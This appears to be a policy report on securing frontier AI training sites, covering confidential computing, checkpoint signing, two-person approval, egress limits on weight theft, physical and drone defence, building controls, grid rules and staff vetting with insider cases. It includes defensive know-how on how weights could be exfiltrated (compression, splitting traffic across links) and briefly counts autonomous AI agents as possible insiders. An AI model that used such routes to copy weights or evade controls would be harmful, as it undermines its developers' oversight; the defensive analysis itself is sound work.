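Encryption can protect weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing protects them during use as well. The hardware sets aside a region that other software on the machine, including the main operating system, can't read. It produces a signed report of the code running in that region. The developer's key server releases the key to the weights only if the report matches a list of approved code.

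This could be useful at a site like Abilene or Colossus 2, where the developer trains on chips that another company owns. The owner's administrators could keep the machines running without being able to read the model. It is one of the few technical answers to the "trust dilemma" that Guo and Tomlinson describe, since the developer doesn't have to rely on the owner's promises.

Confidential computing can't protect weights from the approved code. If an insider adds a line to the training program that copies the weights elsewhere, and a reviewer misses it, the hardware can't detect the theft. Researchers have also extracted secrets from protected regions by attaching equipment to a server's memory, so the operator still has to control physical access to the machines.

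Approving code is harder when training models than when running finished ones. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that companies could already build very secure sites for running finished models if they accepted fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. A training team changes its software constantly, so someone has to review each new version before the key server will accept it. A developer that automates these approvals to save time loses much of the security benefit.

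Operators must also protect the traffic between thousands of chips. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that encrypting a supercomputer's internal traffic might not yet be practical, though better hardware could change this. They suggest using private networks with no route to the outside instead. These networks keep out outsiders, but an insider who can reach the switches could still read unencrypted traffic.

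### Protecting checkpoints

A checkpoint needs encryption so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. It also needs an integrity check so that nobody can change it unnoticed. When the training system saves a checkpoint, it calculates a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes) and signs it with a secret key. Before the run resumes from that checkpoint, the system calculates the hash again and compares it with the signed one.

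Guo and colleagues consider it infeasible to check a supercomputer's whole file system regularly, because it holds so much data. Checking only the checkpoint that a run is about to load is much easier. If 1,000 servers split the work of checking a full trillion-parameter checkpoint of 14 terabytes, each checks 14 gigabytes, which takes seven seconds at 2 gigabytes per second. The temporary copies that some systems keep in servers' memory need the same check, because a run may recover from those instead.

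Comparing hashes shows that a file has not changed since the system saved it, but not that the weights were sound at that point. Poisoned training data or a faulty chip can damage the weights before the system calculates the hash. An attacker who controls the signing key can approve an altered file, so the key should be stored on separate hardware. Old checkpoints also have valid signatures, so unless the signature covers the run identifier and step number, an attacker could swap one checkpoint for another and return the run to an earlier state.

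In July 2026, NIST (2026) proposed a revision of its storage guidance that puts new emphasis on threats to secondary copies of data. For a training site, these copies would include backup checkpoints kept at another location, which may be less well protected than the originals.

### Requiring two people to approve

Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person give final approval to critical actions, such as releasing a model. RAND's security levels go further by requiring more than one person to approve access to weights at SL3 and above. Requiring two people to approve exporting weights, changing firmware or loosening a network limit would stop a corrupt employee, or an attacker with one stolen account, from doing any of these alone. This rule would also restrict AI agents, which Guo and Tomlinson count as possible insiders because they act autonomously.

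Approval by a second person works only if that person pays attention. Failures can interrupt a large training run every few hours, and engineers who had to approve every restart would soon stop reading the requests. It makes more sense to require approval only for rare actions that could expose or change the model. The second person should see the exact command rather than a colleague's description of it.

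Two employees could still conspire. An intruder might also bypass the approval system by taking over the software that runs it, or by reaching a server through its management controller. Another risk is the emergency accounts, which let engineers act alone when the approval system fails. An operator can't easily do without them, but it can raise an alarm whenever someone uses one.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

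Most defences depend on telling intruders from legitimate users. An egress limit works even if all those defences fail, because it caps how fast anyone can send data out of the network.

The 2 TB of working weights in a trillion-parameter model amount to 16 trillion bits. A 10 Gbit/s connection can send them in about 27 minutes, which gives the operator little chance of stopping the leak. At 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), the same transfer takes about 18.5 days, and the operator has a good chance of noticing it.

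| What leaves the site | Size | Time at 10 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model | 14 TB | 3.1 hours | 130 days |
| Its working weights | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 18.5 days |
| The weights compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes | 4.6 days |
| A 10-megabyte file of training code | 0.00001 TB | Under a hundredth of a second | 8 seconds |

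These times assume that the thief can already read the decrypted weights, uses the entire connection and is never interrupted. Legitimate traffic would normally take some of the capacity. To blend in with that traffic, a thief might use only a tenth of the 10 Mbit/s, and would then need about 185 days.

A thief could steal a model faster by compressing it first. Engineers often store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 to make a model cheaper to run, usually with some loss of quality. A thief who accepted the same loss would finish in under five days. A limit based on the size of the original file is therefore too loose.

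Limiting a connection's speed doesn't limit the total amount of data that can leave over time. A 10 Mbit/s connection can carry 108 GB per day, and a thief can send the model in thousands of small pieces that each look harmless. If a site had ten connections and limited each one separately to 10 Mbit/s, a thief who used them all could take the 2 TB model in less than two days. The operator has to limit the combined traffic and also count how much data leaves over weeks or months.

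Slow theft is also difficult because the weights keep changing during training, so pieces copied on different days might not fit together into a working model. The thief would have to keep reading the same old checkpoint or hide a copy inside the site, and the operator could look for signs of both.

An egress limit does little to protect methods, because a 10-megabyte file of training code can leave in eight seconds. It also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive in a pocket. An intruder with an administrator's account could raise a limit that is only a firewall setting, but couldn't use software to speed up a physically slow link.

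The limit on outgoing data also applies to the developer. Training data can still come in quickly, but sending a finished model to the data centres that will run it would take 18.5 days. Staff could instead carry the model on encrypted drives, or open a faster connection for a few hours with approval from two people. Both options are inconvenient, but a site that only trains models would rarely need them.

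### Connecting several sites

When a developer trains one model at several sites, the updates sent between them travel outside the sites' secured perimeters. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept this traffic, or secretly place themselves between two sites and change it. Encryption keeps an eavesdropper from reading the updates. If the equipment at both ends also verifies the other's identity and checks every message for tampering, an attacker can't alter the traffic unnoticed. Someone could still cut the cable, or tell from the volume of traffic when a training run is under way.

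An intruder using the link may be a bigger danger than someone eavesdropping on it. Dedicated fibre can provide 10 terabits per second, enough to carry the 2 TB of weights in less than two seconds. An intruder at a well-guarded site could send a checkpoint to a weaker one and steal it there, and the encryption would hide the file in transit.

A developer therefore has to secure linked sites as if they were one, with the same protection at each site and a limit on data leaving the group as a whole. This is much harder if different companies own the buildings or if the sites have different regulators. A single site that can hold the whole training run takes longer to build but is much simpler to defend.

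### Turning guidance into a standard that inspectors can test

Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that no established standard exists specifically for AI data centre security. Their draft doesn't supply one, because an inspector couldn't use it to decide whether a site had passed. They recommend a hardware root of trust, for example, but don't specify which components it must cover or what would count as a failure.

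NIST already has most of the parts for a standard. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and a companion publication sorts them into baselines for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular kind of system. According to NIST, whoever writes an overlay can select and change controls, add guidance and set values such as how often an operator must perform a task.

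SP 800-234 is an overlay that adapts a standard set of security controls, the moderate baseline, for supercomputers. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May. It adapts 60 controls, out of 288 in the 2025 draft. Guo and Tomlinson plan to build on it, which is sensible because training clusters have much in common with supercomputers.

However, the overlay is meant for a wide range of machines, including ones that many scientists share, and several allowances in the 2025 draft would be risky at a frontier training site. It gives the computing and storage zones the lowest priority for detailed logs, although a copied checkpoint would show up in the storage logs. It accepts that a list of approved software may be impractical where users write their own. Once users have logged in with more than a password, it lets them move between machines without repeating the extra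 check. Guo and Tomlinson, by contrast, recommend "zero trust", which means checking every request, even those from inside the network.

The draft also lets an operator go without emergency power for the computing zone, since an interrupted job can restart. This is reasonable for a training site, and the developer might do more good by spending the money on protecting the weights. However, a regulator applying continuity law to the same hall would probably want emergency power there.

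The Foundation for American Innovation would start from the high baseline of SP 800-53 and then record where training clusters need substitutes for ordinary controls. NIST (2026) assumes only the moderate baseline in the separate overlays it is writing for AI systems. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is also an overlay on SP 800-53, with 43 controls. Because all of these use the same catalogue of controls, NIST could combine the high baseline with the useful parts of SP 800-234 and add requirements for checkpoints and egress.

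An overlay becomes testable when each requirement has a definite value and a way to check it. NIST (2026) set a precedent in May 2026 when it published its enhanced rules for protecting sensitive government information with procedures for assessing them, both in machine-readable form. The table shows what similar tests might look like at a training site, using illustrative values that don't come from NIST.

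| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Researchers' accounts have no route to the management network | From a researcher's account, try to contact every management controller; none should answer |
| Servers with outdated firmware receive no keys | Install an old, signed version on a test server and ask for a key |
| The training system refuses altered checkpoints | Change one bit of a test checkpoint and try to resume from it |
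| Nobody can export weights alone | An administrator tries to export a dummy model without a second approval |
| All outgoing traffic together stays below 10 Mbit/s | Send dummy files by every route at once and measure the total |
| The system clears a chip's memory before another user gets it | Write a known pattern, reassign the chip and look for the pattern |

Inspectors could use spare servers and dummy files to run most of these tests without stopping training. Guo and colleagues recommend assessors who know supercomputers, and they note that operators can rarely afford a test system as large as the real one. A control that works on 100 spare servers may fail on 50,000, so inspectors would also need to examine the live cluster when it stops for maintenance.

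Passing a fixed list of tests would show outsiders that a site's basic defences exist and work. It would not prove that the site could keep out a foreign intelligence service, which might use a flaw that no test covers. Outside experts who try to steal a dummy model by any means they choose could find weaknesses that the list misses.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, proposes that NIST write the standard with its AI centre and the defence and homeland security departments. The standard would be most useful if it also specified whether the landlord, the chip owner or the developer must pass each test. A developer could then write the landlord's tests into its lease, and a regulator such as Ofcom could ask for the results when deciding whether an operator's measures were "appropriate and proportionate".

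## Protecting the site, its power and its cooling

Controls on computers and networks can't stop someone from forcing a door or burning down the substation. Protection against such attacks starts with fences, doors and guards, and extends to the control systems for power and cooling. EU law requires operators to set perimeters and control entrances, but leaves them to decide how strong these should be. Official guidance and building standards are more detailed, but most are voluntary.

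### From the boundary to the rack

Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises on physical security, recommends different approaches to forcible attack and to spying. Its *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) advises operators to deter, detect and delay forcible attackers. Visible fences and patrols discourage them, sensors raise an alarm early, and strong doors delay them until guards arrive.

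Delay helps only if it lasts longer than the response. Suppose an intruder at an invented campus has to get past these barriers:

| Barrier | Time to get past it |
|---|---|
| Boundary fence | 1 minute |
| Open ground | 1 minute |
| Outer door of the building | 3 minutes |
| Door of the data hall | 4 minutes |
| Locked rack | 2 minutes |

The control room needs two minutes to check an alarm on camera, and the guards need another seven to reach the racks. If a sensor detects the intruder at the fence, the guards have 11 minutes and arrive with two to spare. If the first alarm is on the door of the data hall, they have only six minutes and arrive three minutes late. The operator could fix this by putting a sensor on the fence or fitting a hall door that takes over three minutes longer to force.

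The time guards have to respond also depends on the attacker's aim. A saboteur only has to reach the rack, but a thief has to get out as well, so guards who arrive late may still recover a stolen drive. Guards have the least time to protect outdoor equipment. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California by firing rifles from outside the fence. The fence did not delay them, but a solid wall would have blocked their line of fire.

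NPSA recommends placing barriers, access controls and detection as close as possible to the assets that spies want to steal. A spy usually needs to remain unnoticed, so detection matters more than delay. These inner layers also help against insiders, who have already passed the fence. At a training site, the innermost layer should surround the checkpoint storage, the servers that hold encryption keys and the consoles of the management network.

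Large cooling systems create extra ways in. NPSA advises grilles on any duct big enough for a person, and mesh over smaller ones that someone could use to pass a drive out of a secure room. It also recommends locking and monitoring the covers of cable pits. It lists tracking systems that follow an intruder after the first alarm, so guards know where to go.

A tenant can add its own security measures to its landlord's. NPSA's *Data Centre Security* suggests that customers discuss adding their own detection at the level of the rack, room or hall. A developer on a rented campus could put alarms on its storage racks, but the lease would have to specify who responds to them and how quickly.

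Attackers usually study a site before they act, so NPSA tells operators to keep sensitive drawings off public planning websites. A campus of several hundred megawatts will still be visible from satellites, but operators can keep the location of the key servers and the power cable routes out of public documents.

### Which standards bind an operator

EN 50600 is a European series of standards for designing and running data centres, and ISO/IEC 22237 is the international series based on it. Both sort the areas of a site into protection classes, from those open to visitors to the most restricted rooms. *Beyond the Firewall*, an equipment supplier's article in Digitalisation World, describes the arrangement as layers running from the perimeter gate to the individual rack.

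The American equivalent is TIA-942, from the Telecommunications Industry Association. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a report for the think tank New America, describes its four tiers, which depend on power, cooling, cabling, spare equipment and physical security, with Tier 4 the most resilient. A high tier shows that a site can keep working when a component fails, but it is much weaker evidence that the site can keep out a spy.

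EN 50600 suits training sites better because it grades availability and protection separately. A developer could combine modest backup power with the strictest access controls, which makes sense for a site where training can resume from a checkpoint after an outage.

An operator has to follow these standards only if a contract, a licence or a law requires it. NIS2 requires member states to encourage the use of European and international standards, but doesn't impose EN 50600. The NPSA's guidance and CISA's physical security advice for American operators are also voluntary. Building and fire codes are binding, but they mainly protect the people inside. They require exits that open quickly in an emergency, so an operator needs alarms and guards on those doors as well as locks.

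### Who may stop a drone

A fence is no obstacle to a drone, and private operators generally may watch for drones but not disable them.

American federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a serious crime, and communications law bans jamming. Detection also carries some legal risk, because using equipment that reads the signals between a drone and its pilot may break wiretapping laws. Cameras and radar carry less legal risk. CISA's drone advice for infrastructure operators therefore concentrates on detecting and reporting.

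Until recently, only a few federal departments had the power to disable drones. In December 2025, Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the defence authorisation act for 2026, extending that power to state and local police forces whose officers complete federal training. Police may use it to protect critical infrastructure, among other sites. An operator still can't buy a jammer for its own guards. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last five kilometres to a campus in three minutes, so the new power will help only if a trained and equipped team is already close by.

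In Britain, jamming a drone's radio link is an offence, and a data centre operator that damages a drone may also commit a crime. Police can order a pilot to land the drone and, with authorisation, can use jamming equipment. In October 2025 the government announced plans to let troops shoot down drones near military bases, but a commercial data centre would still depend on the police.

EU law lets member states decide who may disable drones, and they generally allow only the police and armed forces to do so. In November 2025 the German cabinet backed a bill to let the armed forces use weapons against drones when helping the police.

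Only armed forces can stop missiles or large attack drones like those that struck Amazon's data centres in March 2026, so a campus abroad depends on its host country's air defences. According to the American Security Project, no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned American AI infrastructure in other countries.

### What walls, spacing and spare sites can achieve

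Concrete walls around transformers can stop bullets and fragments, and steel cages can make small drones explode before they reach the equipment. Neither is likely to withstand a direct hit from a cruise missile. An operator could put the data halls underground, but chillers and generators need a lot of air, so much of that equipment has to stay near the surface. An attack might therefore disable the cooling even if the chips and checkpoints survived.

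Spacing buildings apart limits how much one explosion or fire can destroy. Under the usual scaling law for blasts in the open, it takes eight times as much explosive to produce the same peak pressure at twice the distance. *Data Centre Security*, British guidance for owners, describes a 2021 fire at the French cloud company OVHcloud that destroyed one of four data centres on a campus in Strasbourg and damaged another.

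Spacing halls out within a campus needn't slow training much. A signal takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre of optical fibre, so placing two halls 500 metres apart adds 2.5 microseconds each way. Placing them 500 kilometres apart adds 2.5 milliseconds, a thousand times as long, and requires very fast links across the country.

Using a spare site to protect the model costs much less than using one to protect the training run. Storing an encrypted checkpoint elsewhere takes a few racks of disks, while resuming training there immediately requires a second cluster of the same size. The American Security Project describes a fully fault-tolerant design as one that duplicates everything, including the AI hardware. Few developers would leave that hardware idle, so most would have to interrupt other work to free up chips after an attack.

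### Emanations and secure rooms

Working electronics give off radio waves, sound and heat, and their power use changes with the work they do. Lee describes attackers measuring a server's fan power, the sound of its processor or its electromagnetic field to learn what it is doing. Governments protect classified equipment against such leaks under rules known as TEMPEST. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls outside classified settings.

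Distance is the simplest protection. In open air, a listener 200 metres away receives a hundredth of the radio signal power that would arrive at 20 metres. Where the site boundary is too close, engineers can enclose the equipment in metal. A common American specification for shielded rooms has a target reduction of 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of the signal's power. Any opening can let signals leak, so the doors need conductive seals, the power lines need filters and the air vents need metal honeycombs. Data can pass through the wall on optical fibre, which, unlike copper, doesn't carry radio signals out.

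The draft SL5 standard partly adopts the US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Besides covering emanations, these rules require officials to approve a room before anyone uses it, staff to leave their phones outside, and the walls and alarms to suit the guards' response time. They also require bars or grilles on most openings larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres). An air-cooled data hall can have hundreds of square metres of vents, so its designers would have to plan the cooling around these barriers. Liquid cooling makes this easier because pipes need much smaller openings.

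Suppose a 200 MW campus has five halls, each 100 metres square and ten metres high. Each hall has 24,000 square metres of wall, floor and roof. At $2,000 per square metre, an invented but plausible price, shielding all five would cost $240 million, or about 7 per cent of the price of 140,000 chips at $25,000 each. If the work delayed the campus by three months, the lost computing would be worth about $600 million at the rate of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, which is more than the cost of the shielding.

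An operator may not need to shield everything. A thief would struggle to recover 16 trillion bits of weights from the overlapping signals of thousands of chips, but an encryption key may be only 256 bits long, and anyone who has it can read a stolen checkpoint. The administrators' consoles and the servers that store the keys fit in a few small rooms, so an operator could start by shielding those. Shielding the whole hall makes sense mainly against states that would spend years on a single target.

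### Power and cooling controls

A cooling failure can stop a modern rack in less than a minute. In a rack that gives off 120 kilowatts of heat and contains 50 litres of circulating water, the water warms by almost 0.6°C every second if the chillers stop removing heat, or 20°C in 35 seconds. The chips then slow down and switch themselves off, and losing even one rack can halt the whole training run.

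An intruder who controls the pumps or circuit breakers can cause the same failure in every hall at once. An attack on the operational technology (OT) can also open doors for a thief. According to the American Security Project, CISA teams that simulate attacks have repeatedly found weaknesses in OT, and industrial software with known flaws is still widely used.

Operators defend these systems by dividing them into layers. Sensors, pumps and breakers connect to small industrial computers called controllers. Supervisory servers monitor the controllers, and a buffer network separates those servers from the company's office network and the internet. A firewall at each boundary allows only the few kinds of message the next layer needs. As with the management network, staff should open remote connections for maintenance companies only when a job requires it.

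The training cluster needs some information from the building's controls. For example, if the cooling water is getting too warm, the scheduling software can slow the chips before they fail. A one-way gateway, whose hardware sends data in only one direction, can deliver temperature readings without letting an intruder in the cluster send commands to the pumps. NPSA asks owners whether their building management system connects to clients' networks, and whether staff run it from a secure area rather than the reception desk.

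Separation can fail, so a site also needs controls that work without the network. In November 2023 hackers from Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff had to run the system by hand. A data centre's engineers may have only seconds to switch to manual control. A tank of cold water gives them more time, but it has to be large. Absorbing 200 MW of heat for ten minutes, with the water warming by 10°C, takes about 2,900 cubic metres, a little more than an Olympic swimming pool holds.

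NIST is updating its general advice on these systems. In August it published tips on building controls (Stouffer, 2026, *NIST Releases Tips & Tactics for Building Automation & Control System Cybersecurity*). A month later it released a draft fourth revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which would replace the 2023 version. The draft adds a discussion of building automation and more advice on monitoring networks and protecting the functions that manage them. Comments closed on 30 November, so a final version is unlikely before 2027.

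Neither document is specific to AI data centres. Until NIST publishes the companion to Guo and Tomlinson's draft, operators can apply the general guide, but they will have to work out for themselves how a fault in the controls affects a training run.

### Electricity, water and spare parts

Backup generators can't easily power a whole training campus for long. With cooling and other overheads, a site with 200 MW of IT load might use 260 MW. At a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, its generators would burn about 1.6 million litres a day, or more than 40 road tankers. A developer may do better to back up only the storage, security and management systems, along with enough cooling to shut the chips down safely. If these need 10 MW, the generators would burn about 60,000 litres a day.

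On-site gas turbines, like those that supply Colossus 2, make a data centre less dependent on the grid but more dependent on a gas pipeline. They also add equipment that an attacker can reach from outside the data halls. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor parts of data centres.

Because large transformers are slow to replace, a campus that needs three might install a fourth to be able to lose one without reducing its load. If all four stand side by side, one attack or oil fire could destroy them all, so the operator should put fire walls between them and store another spare elsewhere. Several campuses can share that spare if their transformers have the same design.

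Many cooling systems also depend on a local water company. Large data centres can use up to 5 million gallons (19 million litres) a day, according to the American Security Project, and many of the utilities that serve them have few IT staff. Storage tanks can cover a short interruption. Recirculating the cooling water can reduce the dependence further, though it may use more electricity.

### New duties for large users of electricity

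American data centres may soon have binding duties to the grid. On 22 July 2026 a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused data centres to disconnect. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that this was the largest event of its kind in the history of the grid operator PJM. Demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). The line's protection had worked normally, but the data centres reacted too strongly to the change in voltage. When so much demand disappears at once, the grid briefly has too much power, and its voltage and frequency swing.

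Six days earlier, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the grid, to address this problem. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) requires NERC to file its first standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. National Law Review notes that this may be the first time FERC has considered placing reliability duties directly on a class of electricity consumers.

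The proposed rules would cover computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect to the grid at 100 kV or more, as Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* after the final ballot in October. NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. The standards will not be binding until FERC approves them. In the meantime, NERC offers a guideline, which Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) describes as a bridge.

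These rules avoid the main gap in infrastructure law. The proposed definition, in slides from the Texas grid operator ERCOT (2026), names AI training and doesn't require a site to have customers. If the two 200 MW campuses were in Ohio, the rules would probably cover both, including the one that a developer owns and uses alone. They probably wouldn't cover a campus with its own power plant and no connection to the grid.

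NERC would register the site's owner and operator separately. That should help at a shared site, but "operator" is as unclear here as it is at Abilene. The company that sets the chips' workload has more control over sudden changes in power demand than the company that runs the building.

The first standards would do little to protect a site from attack. The titles in NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) refer to grid connections, data for grid models, communications with grid operators, and the equipment that detects faults. Slides in WECC's *PERC1 Data Center Modeling* (2026), from the reliability body for western North America, list critical infrastructure protection, the name of NERC's existing family of security standards, among possible subjects for a later phase. One of those existing standards, which followed the Metcalf attack, covers the physical security of the most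 important transmission substations, but not a data centre's own equipment.

If NERC extended those standards to large computing sites, private training campuses could have federal security duties for the first time. The standards would aim to protect the grid, but they might also help to protect the model. The American Security Project warns that attackers could use a site's scheduling software to change its demand by more than 100 MW and set off failures elsewhere. That software runs in the same management zone as the tools that control the training run, so a rule that kept intruders out of the scheduler would also make it harder for them to reach the checkpoints.

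### Existing buildings and fast construction

Some protection is easy to add to a finished site. An operator can fit fence sensors, mesh, better locks and cages over transformers while the chips keep running. It can also separate the control networks during planned maintenance. But it can't move halls further apart without rebuilding them, and it may have to remove every rack from a hall to shield it. A developer with an older campus might therefore build one secure hall for its most valuable models and use the rest of the campus for less sensitive work.

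Developers are reluctant to wait for better buildings. xAI said it built its first Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days by converting a former factory. Converting a building saves time, but the operator inherits its location, walls and distance from the road. NPSA warns that mistakes during design and construction can affect the security of the finished data centre.

Money is a smaller obstacle than time. The American Security Project estimates that closing the gaps in American AI infrastructure by 2030 will take at least $2 billion of extra spending on cyber and physical defences, compared with at least $500 billion on computing. Security work doesn't always have to delay a project. The think tank also cites an estimate that 60 per cent of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, with power supply the main constraint on construction. An operator waiting for a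 grid connection could meanwhile install shielding or test its controls.

Operators of large campuses often start training in the first halls while builders are still working on the others. Construction crews pass near live equipment every day, and a temporary gate can undo the protection of a permanent fence. Before loading any model weights, the operator can give the finished halls their own perimeter, with separate entrances, power controls and networks. This takes up space and slows deliveries, but the builders never need to enter the part of the site that holds the model.

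## Vetting staff, suppliers and equipment

A data centre operator has to decide which staff to trust with passes, keys and passwords, and which companies to trust to build and repair its machines. NIST has not yet published guidance on either decision for AI data centres, so operators rely on employment law, trade rules and their own contracts.

### Checks before the first day

An operator hiring an engineer to maintain the disks that hold checkpoints will confirm her identity, right to work, qualifications and previous jobs. It will probably also want to know about criminal convictions, heavy debts and other paid work, since a foreign recruiter can exploit debts and a second employer may be a competitor. The questions it can ask depend on where the site is.

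American employers have the most freedom to vet applicants, but they need an applicant's written consent to buy a report from a background-check company, and must show her the report before rejecting her because of it. A 1988 federal law stops most private companies from using lie detectors on applicants. In California, most employers have to make a conditional offer before asking about convictions.

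A British employer can ask for a basic criminal record certificate, which leaves out spent convictions. It can get fuller records only for certain jobs, such as work with children. In the EU, a private company can process criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it. The applicant's consent is rarely enough, because regulators doubt that someone who needs a job is free to refuse. Australia and China, by contrast, require designated operators to check certain staff.

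A government security clearance goes much further, because investigators examine an applicant's finances, relatives and foreign contacts. In both the United States and Britain, an applicant needs an official sponsor and a role that requires clearance, usually one involving classified material. A commercial developer therefore can't get its storage engineer cleared just because the disks hold a valuable model. Governments could extend sponsorship to frontier sites, but clearance can take months and would exclude many foreign researchers.

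At a rented campus, the landlord employs the guards and electricians. The developer can write the background checks it wants into the lease and have the landlord confirm that each person has passed them. An outside auditor can inspect a sample of the files, so the landlord does not have to give a tenant private information about its staff.

### Access, monitoring and departure

Once the engineer starts work, the operator should give her only the access her current job needs, a principle called least privilege. She can replace a failed disk without the key that decrypts it. The operator can set her pass to open the storage hall only during her shifts, and her maintenance account to expire when each job ends. People who change roles tend to keep their old permissions, so managers need to review permissions regularly.

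Someone could still steal a disk even if a second person must approve their commands, so the operator can also require two people to enter the storage hall together and to stay with old disks until a machine has shredded them. Pairing people from different teams helps, because close colleagues may stop checking each other's work.

Monitoring can reveal unusual behaviour, such as opening 40 disk cabinets when the work order lists two. But spies are rare, so most alarms will be false. If 5,000 people can use a developer's research systems and five of them are spies, software that flags 80 per cent of spies and 1 per cent of everyone else would flag four spies and about 50 honest people. An alert can therefore justify investigating someone, but not dismissing them. If only 50 people can reach the weights, the same software would on average flag fewer than one honest person, so reducing access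 also makes monitoring more useful.

American employers can monitor company devices fairly freely, though some states require notice. European rules are stricter. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Romanian employee, Bogdan Bărbulescu, whose employer had read his private messages without properly warning him. The court's rulings also bind Britain. In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing monitoring software.

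An operator can more easily justify logging who opened a model checkpoint than reporting on employees' politics, which California law bars employers from controlling. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, so an operator that treats every leak as espionage could end up punishing people for lawful warnings.

When an engineer leaves, the operator should immediately cancel her pass and accounts, collect her devices and change any shared passwords she knew. It should also check what she copied in the weeks before she resigned, when she may already have accepted another job. NIST's draft also counts software agents as possible insiders, so they need similar limits.

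### Insider cases so far

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, has the clearest outcome. In March 2024 a grand jury indicted him on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The department alleged that he copied files to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. Prosecutors later added economic espionage charges, and a jury convicted him of both crimes in January 2026. According to the indictment, a colleague also scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. Comparing badge records with his login locations might have exposed this.

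Other cases have produced accusations but no comparable verdict. ByteDance accused an intern of sabotage and later sued him for 8 million yuan. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he took confidential files before leaving for OpenAI.

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's allegations. Around 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room, which he had no permission to enter. On 5 October he allegedly went in and looked behind the television. Security staff found a similar device in a bag with his wallet.

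Prosecutors have charged him only with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage. The judge first kept him in custody, then ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes the judge as saying there was "no spy story" before the court at that point.

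Prosecutors have asked the judge to revoke the bond, and the hearing was due on 3 December. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that prosecutors say they found dozens of recordings, some of which may contain trade secrets, and messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family. A Saudi military official also booked flights for Alfozan's wife and son. Prosecutors treat the booking as a sign of Saudi government support, while his lawyers say the official is a relative of his wife.

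The charge concerns conversations rather than model weights, but a recording of executives discussing research could reveal methods that no egress limit would protect. If prosecutors are right about the number of recordings, many meetings were recorded before anyone noticed. Developers therefore have a reason to search offices for hidden devices, even if the weights are stored hundreds of miles away.

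### Vetting by nationality

Some security specialists want to keep citizens of rival states away from frontier models. A government can pressure an employee's relatives at home, and China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support intelligence work. Opponents say this treats people as suspects because of where they were born and shrinks an already small pool of researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, and 37 per cent in the United States.

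American law bars employers from discriminating based on national origin. It also bars them from rejecting citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law or government contract requires it. Export rules complicate this, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as exporting it to that person's country. An employer may then need a licence, though not for a permanent resident. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

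In Britain, equality law treats nationality as part of race but allows proportionate measures to protect national security. EU law generally stops employers from favouring their own country's citizens over those of other member states. It gives less protection to citizens of non-EU countries, though a ban on one nationality could still amount to ethnic discrimination.

Nationality is also a poor way to find the people who pose a risk. Alfozan's lawyers said he had lived in the United States for 15 years, attended MIT and been a permanent resident since 2020 (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). In *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), the FCC, the American communications regulator, excludes permanent residents when it uses individuals' citizenship to define foreign-adversary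 control. Saudi Arabia is not on the list of adversaries either, so an employer that screened by citizenship in this way would have had no reason to exclude him.

Ding is a Chinese citizen, so a nationality ban would have kept him out, along with thousands of honest researchers. A check for undisclosed outside jobs could have caught him without excluding the others. Asking everyone with access to weights every year about second jobs, foreign funding and pressure on relatives would be fairer than a ban, and probably more effective. Employees who receive a threat also need to be able to report it without losing their jobs.

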